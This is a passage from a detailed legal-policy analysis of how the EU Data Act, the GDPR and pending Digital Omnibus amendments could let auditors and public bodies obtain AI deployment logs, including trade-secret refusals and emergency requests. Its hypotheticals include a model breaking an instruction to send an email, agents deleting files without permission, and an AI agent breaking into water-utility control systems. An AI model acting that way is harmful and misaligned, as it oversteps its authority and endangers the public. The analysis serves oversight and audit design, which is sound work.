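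In the bookkeeper's case, the customer is the accounting-software company, because it has the contract with the developer. Its export should include the system prompt it wrote, the prompts and answers, the tool calls the model sent to its software, and the time and model version. An auditor could use these records to find the fourth email and the instruction that the model broke. The developer would probably withhold the reasoning trace as a trade secret. It might also withhold safety scores, because recital 82 excludes security-related data whose export would create cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

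Article 25 requires the contract to list every category of data the customer can take and every category of internal data the provider withholds to protect trade secrets. Article 26 adds an online register of the data's structures and formats. Before requesting any data, an auditor could also learn a good deal from these documents about what a developer records.

### Handing the export to an auditor

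The software company can't "switch" to an auditor, because an auditor is not a rival cloud service, but it may move its data to its own servers. The developer must assist anyone the company authorises to help with the move, and Chapter VI does not restrict whom the company then shows the logs to. The auditor would also be free of the repairer's duties under Article 6, including the ban on gaining insights into production methods, because those duties apply only to recipients of data from connected products.

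The main drawback is that a completed switch ends the contract, and few companies will give up a model they depend on for the sake of an audit. Two other provisions might let them keep it. Article 23 also protects customers who use several providers at once, so a company could argue for copying its data to a second service while keeping the first. The developer may charge the cost of these parallel transfers even after 12 January 2027, when switching charges must end. Under Chapter IV, if one business imposes a term on another that stops it from getting a copy of data it provided or generated, the term is presumed unfair, and unfair terms are not binding. This removes a contractual obstacle but doesn't oblige the developer to build an export tool or keep the logs.

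Evidence could be lost under Article 25's timetable. The notice period can last two months, and the transfer can take another 30 days, or up to seven months if the developer shows that a faster transfer is technically unfeasible. Article 25 does not expressly stop routine deletion in the meantime, so a record that the developer deletes after 30 days could be gone before the transfer begins. After the transfer, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data, and then the developer must erase it. Erasure protects the people in the logs, but it also destroys the original records that an auditor could use to check whether the export is complete.

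With a working export, a software company with three million logged conversations could give an auditor all of them at once, as many as the volunteers in the earlier example supplied in 30 days. The sample would include users who would never have volunteered, but only from a company willing to take part. Including those users also makes an export more intrusive than collecting conversations from volunteers. The company would need a legal basis under the GDPR for showing an auditor what its customers' staff typed, including anything about other people.

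Article 31 exempts test versions that a provider offers for a limited time, so records from an early trial of a new model might be out of reach. It also relaxes some duties for custom-made services, but customers keep their right to export. The Digital Omnibus would loosen the rules further for custom-made services under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Simmons & Simmons report that two committees of the European Parliament want to delete this exemption, partly because providers could relabel standard products as custom-made. An AI developer that had adjusted a model for one bank might relabel it this way.

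It is doubtful that anyone will enforce these rights soon. Many large cloud providers have published standard contract additions for the Data Act, but Taylor Wessing reports that awareness among customers is patchy and that there is no immediate sign of national regulators preparing to act.

### What individuals can get under the GDPR

People who use a consumer chat app can rely on the GDPR instead. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, normally free and within a month. Article 20, the right to data portability, lets them get a machine-readable copy of the data they provided and take it to another company. According to the Data Act's recital 35, portability applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and a company must transmit the data directly to another only where that is technically feasible. The Data Act drops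 these conditions only for connected products.

Access is the more useful of the two rights for auditing because it isn't limited to what the user provided. A safety score on a named account is information about a person, so an access request should cover it. The developer could object that disclosure would harm others' rights, and would probably count its own trade secrets among those rights.

The GDPR also gives rights to people the Data Act does not cover. If the customer in hospital ever learned of the record, they could ask for the personal data about them in the bookkeeper's prompt. Someone would then have to search free text for the customer's name. The request would probably go to a business using the program, because the developer typically handles such data on that business's instructions.

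The table compares what the software company could export with what the bookkeeper could get by an access request.

| Part of the record | Software company's export | Bookkeeper's access request |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp and model version | Yes | The time, and perhaps the version |
| System prompt | Yes, the company wrote it | No, it is not about the bookkeeper |
| Prompt | Yes | Yes, perhaps without the sick customer's name |
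| Reasoning trace | Probably not | Only what concerns the bookkeeper, if that |
| Tool call | Yes | In part; the recipients' details concern other people |
| Output | Yes | Yes |
| Safety flag | Probably not | Arguable |

Many individual access requests can together provide evidence about a whole system. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, mentions that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. The article covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights. If so, the Omnibus could also weaken access requests as a method that auditors might use.

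Researchers can ask chatbot users to download their chat history, remove anything too private and donate the rest, but some people drop out at each step. If half of those invited agree, half of those who agree obtain their file, and half of those with a file upload it, 1,000 invitations produce 125 histories. Donors may also delete embarrassing conversations beforehand, which researchers can't detect, and the sample has the other limits of opt-in samples. However, researchers can interview donors about things a developer's log wouldn't show, such as whether someone who asked about tablets at midnight followed the advice.

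### Terms that a log-access law could inherit

Neither export nor donation gives auditors their own right of access. A new law would have to create one, and Chapter III of the Data Act already contains terms for it. The chapter applies whenever EU law, or national law that complies with it, obliges one business to make data available to another. Under Article 50, this includes duties in laws that enter into force after 12 September 2025. The chapter covers any private-sector data, so the logs wouldn't have to come from a connected product. If the EU passed a law in 2028 requiring developers to open their logs to private auditors, Chapter III would apply unless that law provided otherwise.

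The developer would then have to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it gave one evaluator a continuous feed and a comparable evaluator a monthly sample, it would need an objective reason for the difference and would have to show that it was not discriminating. Article 8 also applies the list of unfair terms in Chapter IV, under which a business that imposes a contract on another may not reserve the exclusive right to decide whether the data it supplied conform to the contract. A developer therefore could not make itself the sole judge of whether it had handed over the complete logs. A term giving the developer a veto over the auditor's report is not on the list, so the auditor would have to prove that the term grossly deviated from good commercial practice.

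Article 9 allows the developer to charge reasonable compensation, which may include a margin. Small and medium-sized enterprises and non-profit research organisations pay at most the cost of making the data available, if they have no larger partner or linked company. That cost can include formatting, transmission and storage, but recital 47 excludes the cost of collecting or producing the data. The developer must explain its calculation in enough detail for the auditor to check it.

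Even if the charge is capped at cost, it may be large, because someone has to remove personal details from free text. If an auditor requests a million records, software clears 98% of them and a person spends three minutes on each of the other 20,000, the work takes 1,000 hours and costs €40,000 at €40 an hour. The Act's list of costs doesn't mention redaction for business recipients, but recital 47 includes processing that is necessary to make the data available, so the developer could probably charge the auditor for it. The public consultation on the draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the calculation of reasonable compensation* (2026) closed on 20 February 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. A log-access law could lower or abolish the payment, since Article 9 allows other laws to do so.

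Article 10 lets parties take disputes over terms to certified settlement bodies, which must decide within 90 days of receiving a case. If a developer keeps logs for only 30 days, the disputed logs could be gone two months before the decision. The decision also binds the parties only if both agreed to that in advance, and the Commission's FAQ describes the procedure as voluntary. A reluctant developer could decline and wait for the auditor to go to court. A log-access law that borrowed the 90-day limit would need to make the decision binding and require the developer to preserve the records until it is issued.

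Other parts of Chapter III would need adjusting. Article 8(4) forbids a data holder to give data to a recipient unless a user has requested it under Chapter II. A literal reading would block the access the new law was meant to create, although a court would probably treat the later and more specific law as an exception. Article 8(6) protects trade secrets unless the new law provides otherwise. Under Article 11, a recipient that uses data for unauthorised purposes or discloses it unlawfully may have to erase it, pay compensation and withdraw anything made with the data. A developer might invoke this against a critical report that quoted its logs, so the law should state that publishing audit findings is an authorised purpose.

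### Whether an auditor is a "data recipient"

All these terms depend on the auditor being a "data recipient". Article 2(14) defines one as a person or organisation, other than the user, that receives data from the data holder while acting for purposes related to its trade, business, craft or profession. The definition expressly includes those who receive data because EU law requires it. Auditing is a profession, so a commercial evaluator should qualify. A charity should qualify too, because Article 9 sets a price for non-profit research organisations, which would make no sense if they couldn't be recipients. Volunteers who examine logs in their spare time probably wouldn't qualify.

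| Who receives the logs | Data recipient under Chapter III? |
|---|---|
| Commercial auditor in the EU | Yes; a large firm may have to pay a margin |
| Non-profit research organisation in the EU | Yes, at cost if it has no larger partner or linked company |
| Evaluator with no presence in the EU | No, because Article 1 covers only recipients in the Union |
| Regulator using its own powers | No, because it is not acting for a trade or profession |
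| Private auditor working for a regulator | Doubtful |

The last row matters because a legislature might well prefer regulators to send the auditors. Under Recital 66, the Act does not affect requirements to access data for checking compliance, including where a public body assigns the checking to someone else. An auditor sent by a regulator to check a developer's compliance might therefore be unable to rely on the Act's price cap or its ban on discrimination, though it would have both if the log-access law gave it a right in its own name. A legislature that wanted auditors sent by regulators to have these protections would have to write them into the new law.

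## When a data holder may refuse on trade-secret grounds

An auditor with a legal right to deployment logs could still get very little if the developer could remove anything it called a trade secret. The Data Act uses the definition in the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, under which a trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is reasonably protected by whoever controls it. Trade secrets, unlike patents, are not listed in a register, so an auditor can't check a developer's claim against one.

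The Data Act's rules on trade secrets differ by chapter. A cloud provider can leave its trade secrets out of a customer's export because the definition of exportable data excludes them. The maker of a connected product usually has to disclose its secrets, and the rules in Chapter II focus on keeping them confidential afterwards.

### The steps before a refusal

Suppose the tractor's engine data reveal how the maker times its fuel injection, which rivals would like to know. Articles 5(9) to 5(12) govern what the maker can do when the farmer wants the data sent to the repairer. (Articles 4(6) to 4(9) set nearly identical rules for data that go to the farmer.)

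The maker first marks the data it considers secret, including in the metadata. If the secret belongs to another company, such as the supplier of the injection system, that company marks it. The maker and the repairer then agree on proportionate measures to keep the data confidential. Recital 31 of the EU Data Act lists confidentiality agreements, strict access protocols, technical standards and codes of conduct among the options. The repairer may receive secrets only as far as strictly necessary for the job it has agreed with the farmer.

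If the maker and the repairer can't agree on confidentiality measures, or if the repairer breaks the agreement, the maker may withhold the data marked as trade secrets or suspend their supply. It must explain its decision in writing and tell the competent authority which measures were not agreed or carried out. The maker must still give the repairer the unmarked data.

The maker may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances. It must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards. It must show this case by case for the specific data requested, give its reasons in writing, and notify the authority. The Act names three kinds of evidence in particular: how enforceable trade-secret protection is outside the EU, how confidential the data are, and how unique and new the product is.

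The farmer or the repairer can go to court over a decision to withhold or refuse. Either can also complain to the competent authority, which decides whether the maker has to share the data and on what conditions. If both sides agree, a dispute settlement body can take the case instead.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* arranges these rules in three tiers: disclosure with safeguards, temporary withholding, and refusal. Withholding is probably the most useful tier for a reluctant company, because it requires only a failure to agree on safeguards, while refusal requires proof of likely damage. A company can cause that failure by demanding safeguards the other side can't afford. The Act sets no deadline for the negotiation, and the authority can overrule excessive demands only after somebody complains.

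### What "highly likely" requires

According to recital 31, serious economic damage means "serious and irreparable economic loss". Losing some repair work to an independent workshop should not count, since the Act is meant to allow that kind of competition. The holder also has to prove the damage before it happens, because the data have not yet left the company. ADVANT Nctm's *Trade secrets and the Digital Omnibus* warns that companies that haven't documented the value of their secrets will have no arguments when they need them.

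The test depends on how probable the damage is. Suppose an AI developer estimates a 2% chance that an audit will leak its reasoning traces, and a loss of €1 billion if that happens. The expected loss of €20 million is a reasonable concern, but a 2% chance is far below "highly likely", so the developer could only ask for better safeguards, not refuse access.

Safety thresholds are the scores at which a filter blocks a request. If they leaked, criminals could learn to stay just below them, and the harm to the public might far exceed the developer's financial loss. Recital 31 lets the holder cite a possible negative impact on cybersecurity, but only as part of its case for economic damage. A log-access law would probably need a separate ground for refusing to share information that is dangerous but not especially valuable commercially.

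Taking the product's novelty into account could help an auditor. Traces from a model that the developer replaced a year ago are worth less to rivals than traces from last week, so the developer would find it harder to refuse an auditor who accepted older logs. Older logs would suit a study of past failures, but not the continuous auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

### The default for a new access law

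A separate log-access law would start from a rule less favourable to auditors than Chapter II. Under Article 8(6), a legal duty to share data with a recipient does not extend to trade secrets unless EU law, or national law that complies with it, provides otherwise. If a new law required developers to give accredited auditors access to their deployment logs without mentioning trade secrets, a developer could remove the reasoning traces and safety scores as trade secrets. It would not have to negotiate safeguards, prove any damage or notify anyone, because those duties belong to Chapter II. The auditor could argue in court that the material was not secret, but showing that disclosure was harmless would not help.

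The legislature could prevent this with one clause stating that the duty includes trade secrets and that Articles 5(9) to 5(12) apply. It would also protect the developer against claims by its customers. According to recital 31, the Trade Secrets Directive treats the disclosure of a secret as lawful where EU or national law requires it. A developer that opens its logs voluntarily lacks this protection for secrets its customers have typed in, and must rely on its contracts with them.

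### Whose secrets a log holds

A deployment log can contain trade secrets from several companies. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how well each claim fits the Directive's definition.

| Part of the log | Who might hold a secret in it | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever wrote it: the developer in its own chat app, the software company in the bookkeeper's case | Moderate; users sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions, and some developers publish theirs |
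| Reasoning trace | The developer | Strong if customers never see it |
| Safety scores and thresholds | The developer | Strong |
| Usage volumes | The developer | Fairly strong; rivals could estimate its revenue |
| Code or documents in a prompt | The business customer, or that customer's own clients | Strong if the customer guards them elsewhere |
| Output | Usually the customer, if anyone | Weak for the developer in a single answer, stronger in a large collection |

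The trade-secret claim over outputs is stronger for a large collection because the Directive also protects information that is secret "as a body". Each user knows their own answers, but nobody outside the developer has a million of them together. Usage volumes can be secret in the same way, since a complete set of timestamps shows how much traffic the developer handles and when it grows. The auditor needs the total traffic to calculate how often a failure occurs, but it could report the rate and keep the total confidential.

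In the bookkeeper's case, the Data Act's steps would work fairly well. The building firm has asked for the record, so its list of late payers is no obstacle. The software company would mark its system prompt as a trade secret, and the developer would do the same for the reasoning trace and the safety score. The auditor can't explain the fourth email without the instruction and the trace, so both are strictly necessary, but the exact score probably isn't. Showing one trace to one auditor bound to confidentiality is very unlikely to cause irreparable loss, so the developer would have little basis for refusing.

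The necessity test is much harder to apply to a random sample of a million conversations. The auditor can't show that any particular record is necessary before reading it, so the test would have to apply to the sample as a whole. The auditor could then argue that a smaller sample would be too likely to miss a rare failure.

Such a sample would also contain the secrets of thousands of businesses, and the developer often couldn't tell which passages were secret. A contract pasted into a prompt may be a public template or a confidential bid. Under the Act's rules, each customer would have to mark its own secrets, but contacting them all would take months and would warn anyone misusing the model. It would be more practical to treat all free text as confidential from the start.

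The right of refusal also protects customers' secrets poorly. Recital 31 gives the right to "a data holder who is a trade secret holder", and the Directive defines a trade secret holder as someone who lawfully controls the secret. A developer that merely stores a customer's source code probably does not qualify. It could insist on safeguards but could not refuse access in order to prevent damage to the customer. The customer could not refuse either, unless it was itself the data holder. A log-access law should therefore give business customers some way to object, perhaps by flagging particular projects in advance.

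### Distillation and the value of bulk logs

Bulk disclosure is especially risky for developers because of distillation, the training of one model on another model's outputs. A rival collects many prompts and the stronger model's answers, then adjusts its own model's parameters to make those answers more likely. With enough examples, the rival's model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without the rival having to do the research behind them.

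A similar concern exists outside AI. Hogan Lovells notes that data from connected products could help someone reverse-engineer a product or an algorithm. Simmons & Simmons reports that ETSI, a European standards body, published security requirements for AI computing platforms in June 2026 to reduce risks such as model extraction (copying a model or its abilities).

The answers alone may be worth little more to a rival than the output it can already buy from the developer. If a million logged conversations contain 2,000 tokens of output each, and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, the rival could buy the same amount of text, two billion tokens, for $20,000. In practice it would cost more, because developers commonly forbid this use in their terms and can close accounts they suspect of it.

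But logs also contain material that customers can't buy. Reasoning traces show intermediate steps that a developer may hide from customers or only summarise. Prompts show what people ask for, and records of long tasks show which tools the model chose, what mistakes it made and how it recovered. A few thousand good traces may be enough to improve an already capable model, so disclosing even a small sample may be harmful.

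A rival training on leaked traces would be a fairly good example of irreparable loss under the refusal test. The developer could have the files erased, but the rival's model would retain what it had learned from them unless a court had the model withdrawn. The case for refusal is therefore strongest when an auditor wants its own copy of millions of traces. It is weak when the auditor reads them on the developer's servers and can take away only notes, because the test concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

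### An auditor with several clients

An auditor can reply that it doesn't build models and so has no reason to distil one. Recital 30 lets the farmer send data to a repairer even though the repairer may compete with the maker's own workshops. If the Act allows that, it should be easier to accept an auditor that sells no competing product.

The weakness in this reply is that few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so the same organisation may work for several developers. An evaluator who had read one developer's traces could use what they learned to advise another on its safety filters, without copying any files and perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. Evaluators also change jobs, sometimes to work for developers. A ban on building a competing product would not cover either situation.

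Working for several developers also has benefits. An evaluator who has seen the same failure in three models will recognise it sooner in a fourth, and the public gains when a weakness in one model leads to checks on the others. A law could let auditors share types of failure between clients but require a separate team for each developer's raw traces. It could also bar members of those teams from joining a rival for a year or so. Separate teams would be hard to staff, since an organisation with 12 specialists and four clients would have only three people for each. For a small auditor, working on the developer's servers may be a more realistic safeguard, although staff could still remember what they saw.

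### Remedies after a leak

Article 11 lets the data holder protect data in advance, for example through encryption. It also gives the holder remedies if a recipient lies to get the data, uses them for an unauthorised purpose, discloses them unlawfully, fails to maintain the agreed safeguards or removes technical protection. On request, the recipient must erase the data and all copies, tell the user what happened and compensate whoever suffered from the misuse. If there is a serious risk of significant harm, the recipient must also stop selling or using goods, services or derived data based on the knowledge it gained.

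An auditor that trained a model on the logs would probably have to withdraw it under this rule. These remedies are directed at the recipient, so if a rival got the logs from a careless auditor, the developer would have to use the Trade Secrets Directive against the rival. The directive prohibits using a secret if the user knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who disclosed it unlawfully, and a court can order the infringer to stop. Such an order protects the developer much less if the rival is in a country that won't enforce it.

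### The fight over a third-country exception

In response to that problem, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a new ground for refusal to Articles 4(8) and 5(11). A data holder could refuse to disclose a trade secret if it showed a high risk of unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure by entities in, or controlled by, countries with weaker protection than the EU. Poor enforcement abroad is currently only evidence of likely economic damage, but under the proposal it could justify a refusal without proof of such damage. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note from the Council's presidency to the member states' ambassadors, the Commission left the existing ground unchanged in substance.

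Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France as supporting stronger trade-secret protection. The presidency's note adds that some delegations wanted to end the automatic notice to the competent authority after a refusal, because they found the required proof of damage too bureaucratic. For AI logs, that notice would be worth keeping. If a developer refused 40 auditors in a year, each auditor might know only about its own case, but the authority would see the pattern.

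Accounts of the Council's summer drafts differ on how far they lowered the threshold. Simmons & Simmons says the 22 June text keeps the Commission's new ground for refusal and adds guidance on demonstrating serious economic damage. Greenberg Traurig finds much larger changes, reading the Council's compromise text as dropping the words "exceptional circumstances", replacing "highly likely" with "likely", and turning the required kinds of evidence into examples.

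The recitals of the 22 June text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) still limit refusals to "justified, exceptional circumstances". The presidency may have rewritten the articles without fully updating the recitals, which would leave courts with two standards to reconcile. Czechia's reaction supports Greenberg Traurig's reading. In comments that the Council circulated after a meeting on 15 June, Czechia objected that the draft made the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermined the Act's main principles.

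The position ambassadors approved on 21 October strengthened trade-secret protection again, after a compromise failed two weeks earlier. Rijo, citing Agence Europe, calls this protection one of Germany's red lines. The Council therefore seems unlikely to have returned to the stricter test of 2023, though the summer wording is only a rough guide to its final position.

Germany and Austria still voted against it. Austria had rejected the earlier compromise partly because it lacked clear rules for access requests involving trade secrets, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). Austria argued that later Commission guidelines would not give companies enough certainty. Germany may have had other reasons, since *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* mentions that it wanted the package's effects assessed first.

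Simmons & Simmons report that drafts from two European Parliament committees would make refusal harder than the Commission proposes. The Legal Affairs Committee's draft would delete the new ground and keep refusal as a last resort. The Internal Market Committee's draft would forbid "generalised assumptions" about a country, an owner or a type of recipient. Under that draft, a holder could refuse only if proportionate safeguards, including secure access, could not address a specific risk, and the authority would have to review refusals quickly. The joint draft of the two lead committees does not address trade secrets, which Simmons & Simmons take to mean that those committees accept the Commission's wording.

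Much of industry wants broader trade-secret protection. In June, business confederations from Germany, France, Italy and elsewhere complained that the Council's compromise was diluting the Commission's proposal. In a joint statement published by the Czech Confederation of Industry (SPCR, 2026), business groups asked legislators to exclude trade secrets from the Act entirely, because even the improved Council draft required proof of economic harm in each case. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) opposes the package, arguing that it weakens protections in the name of streamlining the rules.

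### Consequences for US developers and non-EU auditors

The table shows what each version would mean for AI logs if a log-access law copied its wording. It assumes the auditor has an EU subsidiary, because the Act gives no right to data to recipients without a presence in the EU.

| Version | US developer that receives a request | EU subsidiary of a non-EU auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Act in force | Must share with safeguards unless serious, irreparable loss is highly likely | The parent's home country matters only as evidence of such loss |
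| Commission's proposal | Could also refuse auditors with ties to countries with weaker protection | Could be refused for a high risk of misuse, without proof of economic loss |
| Council's summer draft, as Greenberg Traurig read it | Could also refuse any auditor if serious damage was merely likely | Faces both the new ground and the lower general threshold |
| Legal Affairs Committee's draft | As now | As now |
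| Internal Market Committee's draft | Would have to identify a specific risk that safeguards can't deal with | Its country or owner alone would not justify a refusal |
| Full exclusion of trade secrets | Could keep back anything that met the definition | In the same position as an EU auditor |

Lowering the general threshold to "likely" would not help developers much against a careful auditor. A 2% chance of a leak isn't likely either, so the developer still couldn't refuse access on that ground. The third-country ground could matter more, since a developer could argue that a small chance of an enormous loss is a "high risk". An auditor would answer that the phrase refers to the chance of misuse, not to the size of the loss.

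The Council's June recitals describe the aim as protecting European businesses, but the Act's definition of a data holder doesn't depend on nationality, so a US developer could also rely on the new ground. Using it against a US auditor would be awkward, because the developer would have to argue that its own country protects trade secrets badly. A European developer could make that argument more comfortably. The factors listed in the recitals include foreign disclosure obligations that conflict with EU law, and a US auditor might have to hand over documents in a lawsuit at home. A British auditor would be harder to refuse, because UK law still contains the rules that implemented the Directive.

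Under the same recitals, an outsider can control an organisation without owning it if financing or a contract gives the outsider decisive influence. A non-profit evaluator in Berlin that depended on one American donor might therefore have to answer a developer's questions about its funding before it saw any logs. But the recitals require refusals to fit the particular case, so a developer could not automatically turn away every auditor with American connections.

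They would also have everyone involved keep a refusal and its reasons confidential, to protect the trade secrets. A repairer loses little by keeping quiet about a refusal, but an auditor's only leverage may be to report publicly that a developer denied it access. A log-access law that copied this rule would need to let auditors disclose at least that they were refused.

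## Public bodies' requests for company data in an exceptional need

Chapter V of the European Union's Data Act (Articles 14 to 22) lets public bodies demand data from a company without a user's involvement. Under the chapters described so far, a company has to hand over data only when a user, such as a farmer or cloud customer, asks for them or another law requires disclosure. National, regional and local authorities can use Chapter V, as can the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and other EU bodies. It covers any private-sector data, so Chapter II's exclusions of content and derived data, which could cover much of a deployment log, should not apply.

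A public body requesting company data must show an "exceptional need". Recital 63 describes such needs as unforeseeable and limited in time, unlike needs that are planned, periodic or frequent.

### A declared emergency or a task set by law

The emergency route requires a public emergency, which Article 2(29) defines as an exceptional situation, limited in time, that harms the population of the EU or of all or part of a member state. It must also threaten serious and lasting effects on living conditions or on economic or financial stability, or substantial and immediate damage to economic assets. Examples include public health emergencies, natural disasters and major cybersecurity incidents. An authority must have determined that there is an emergency, or officially declared one, under EU or national procedures. If a chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous advice about medicines, public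 bodies could not use this route until an authority had taken that step, however strong the evidence of harm.

The public-task route covers other exceptional cases, in which a public body can't carry out a specific task without specific data. A law must explicitly provide for the task.

| | Emergency route | Public-task route |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways of getting the data | None that is timely and effective under equivalent conditions | The body has exhausted all of them |
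| Personal data | Pseudonymised, if non-personal data are not enough | None |
| Company's time to object | 5 working days | 30 working days |
| Payment | None, except to small companies that claim it | Costs plus a reasonable margin, with an exception for some official statistics |
| Small companies | Covered | Exempt |

The public-task route might seem to suit AI oversight, because a legislature could give an AI safety institute a task that needs log data, such as finding out how often AI agents delete files without permission. But the institute would first have to try buying the data at market rates and relying on existing disclosure duties. Article 15 even lists the adoption of new legislation among the means to exhaust. The institute could then ask only for non-personal data, such as the number of deletions by model version. If it wanted the same figures every year, its need would be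 periodic and arguably no longer exceptional. (Official statistics are usually periodic too, and the Act names them as an example, so the boundary is not sharp.)

An inquiry held after an emergency would probably also have to use the public-task route, because Article 15 lists recovery from an emergency among the public tasks. It could not get personal data by that route.

### Making and contesting a request

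In its request, a public body must specify the data, demonstrate the exceptional need and cite the law that assigns its task. It must also explain how it will use the data and for how long, justify its choice of company, name anyone else who will receive the data and set a deadline. The volume and detail of the data requested must be proportionate to the need, so a request for "all logs" would probably fail.

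Requests are normally public. Each member state's data coordinator, the authority that acts as the main contact point for the Act, publishes national bodies' requests online unless publication would endanger public security. The Act makes no such exception for requests from the Commission, the ECB and other EU bodies. During a cyberattack, publishing which records investigators want could show the attacker which methods the investigators have noticed.

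The company can decline or ask for changes on three grounds: it doesn't control the data, another body has already made a similar request for the same purpose and has not reported erasing the data, or the request doesn't meet the legal conditions. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to the competent authority in the company's member state. When the company is in a different member state from the public body, that authority examines the request first and can reject it before it reaches the company. Under Recital 107, an authority enforcing these rules should not make requests itself, to avoid conflicts of interest.

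Chapter II lets a company decline a request because of expected damage to its business, but a company can't decline a public body's request on that ground. Under Article 19, the public body may demand trade secrets only as far as strictly necessary and must have protective measures in place before the company discloses them. A developer could object if the public body didn't commit to those measures, but it couldn't withhold reasoning traces merely because a leak would damage its business.

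The limits on use would also suit an investigator better than the duties placed on a repairer would, because Article 19 bans using insights into production methods to develop or improve a competing product, but doesn't ban gaining those insights. An investigator could therefore examine whether the way a developer trained its model caused an agent's behaviour, if the request covered that purpose.

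### Delegated technical inspections

Article 17(4) lets a public body pass the data to a third party to which it has delegated "technical inspections or other functions" in a publicly available agreement. This third party is the Act's closest equivalent to an appointed auditor. The Act doesn't define technical inspections, but "other functions" seems broad enough to include analysing logs. A cybersecurity agency with few AI specialists could hire an evaluator that knows how AI agents fail. The evaluator could be a commercial company, since the provision doesn't require a non-profit.

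The inspector takes on the public body's duties under Article 19, including confidentiality, limits on use and erasure. The public body must name the inspector in its request if it already expects to share the data, and must notify the developer when it shares them. The developer can complain to the competent authority but cannot veto the choice of inspector.

However, the inspector gets only what the public body has requested and received. Article 17(4) gives the inspector no right to ask the developer for more data, search its servers or interview its staff. The inspector might therefore never find out if the developer left out the worst sessions.

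Article 17(4) also has no rule on conflicts of interest, so a public body could appoint an evaluator that the same developer pays for other work. Article 21 is stricter. It lets public bodies share the data with researchers, but only if they work on a non-profit basis or have a public-interest mission recognised in law. It also excludes organisations under significant commercial influence if this is likely to give companies preferential access to the results. Researchers may keep the data for up to six months after the public body erases its copy, which leaves some time to check a disputed finding. A log-access law could combine the two articles by applying Article 21's independence test to inspectors appointed under Article 17(4).

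The chapter doesn't settle whether an inspector may publish its conclusions. It bars public bodies from releasing the data for general reuse or using it in ways incompatible with the stated purpose. An authority that wants to publish a report should list publication as an intended use in its request.

### Compliance checks and offences

Article 16 leaves intact the duties in other laws to report information, answer requests for it or demonstrate compliance. It also makes Chapter V unavailable to public bodies that are preventing, investigating or prosecuting criminal or administrative offences. According to recital 68, these bodies should rely on their powers under other laws. For AI, those include the inspection powers in the EU's AI Act.

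This limit would exclude many audits of an AI developer. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its legal obligations is checking compliance, and if a breach could lead to a fine, the work may also count as investigating an administrative offence. Describing the audit as research would not help much, because the request must cite the legal provision that gives the public body its task. A private inspector hired under Article 17(4) would face the same limit, because the inspector only carries out the public body's own task.

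The exclusion seems to depend on the activity, not on the type of body. After a cyberattack, an agency restoring services could request data under Chapter V, but police looking for the attacker could not. The agency may share the data with other public bodies only for the tasks that justified its request, so the police would have to get the logs from the developer under criminal law.

### A request for two weeks of agent logs

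Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools, breaks into the control systems of several water utilities. A start-up built the agent on a frontier developer's model. The government declares a major cybersecurity incident, and the national cybersecurity agency asks the model's developer for two weeks of the agent's logs.

If the developer handles 30 million agent sessions in two weeks, a request for all of them would be disproportionate. The agency could limit its request to sessions that used the start-up's account and contacted one of the utilities, which might leave 12,000. It would also have to show that it can't get the data in time by other means. If the developer offers to hand over the logs, the agency arguably has no exceptional need, so it would mostly compel disclosure from unwilling companies.

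The developer is not the only possible source:

| Company | What it could supply | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Prompts, tool calls, outputs, model version, safety flags and any reasoning traces it kept | It may argue that it only processes the data for the start-up and is not the data holder |
| Start-up | The agent's standing instructions, tool permissions and customer accounts | It may claim compensation if it is a small enterprise |
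| Cloud provider | Records of network traffic and machine activity | It may not control its customers' content |
| Water utilities | Records of what the agent did on their systems | A utility that is a public sector body has no duty under Chapter V, though a public undertaking may have one |

The agency must start with non-personal data. Timestamps, model versions and the commands sent to the pumps might be enough to show how the agent got in and what it changed. To find out whether one person was behind 40 of the sessions, the agency would need pseudonymised data, in which the same random code replaces that person's account name in every session. Full anonymisation would break the link between the sessions. The agency still would not learn the person's name, but it would have to notify the data protection authority of this part of the request.

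The developer also has to remove names from the free text. If software clears 98% of the 12,000 sessions and a person spends ten minutes on each of the other 240, the manual review takes 40 hours. The developer pays for this work, because public bodies receive data for an emergency response free of charge. The agency may not need a copy of the sessions, since recital 8 encourages methods that analyse data where they are stored. It could agree to run its searches on the developer's servers and keep only the results.

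Reasoning traces are probably trade secrets, but they might reveal which utility the agent planned to attack next. The agency would then have a good argument that disclosing them was strictly necessary. It would struggle to make that argument for the exact thresholds of the developer's safety filters.

The developer may delete some of the logs before the agency gets them. Suppose the agent first broke in on day 0, the developer deletes each log after 30 days, and the request arrives on day 23. The developer has five working days to object, usually a week, so it can object on day 30, just as it starts to delete the oldest logs. Chapter V sets no fixed deadline for the competent authority to settle the dispute. Deleting logs after a valid request would arguably breach the duty to supply them, but the chapter doesn't expressly suspend routine deletion. If deletion continued, all the requested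 logs would be gone after two more weeks of dispute.

A developer based outside the EU might dispute whether Chapter V binds it. Article 1 applies several other parts of the Act to companies wherever they are established, but has no such wording for companies that receive Chapter V requests. The agency could turn to the developer's European subsidiary, which might reply that only its parent company controls the logs.

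Without the declared emergency, the request would fail. Suppose the agency wanted two weeks of logs every quarter to see whether agents were becoming more dangerous. Its need would be planned and periodic, and Recital 66 leaves such needs to other laws, particularly where authorities know in advance which data they want and which companies hold them. The agency also could not get personal data. If it wanted to check whether the developer was obeying the law, it would have to use other powers.

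### The proposal to keep only the emergency route

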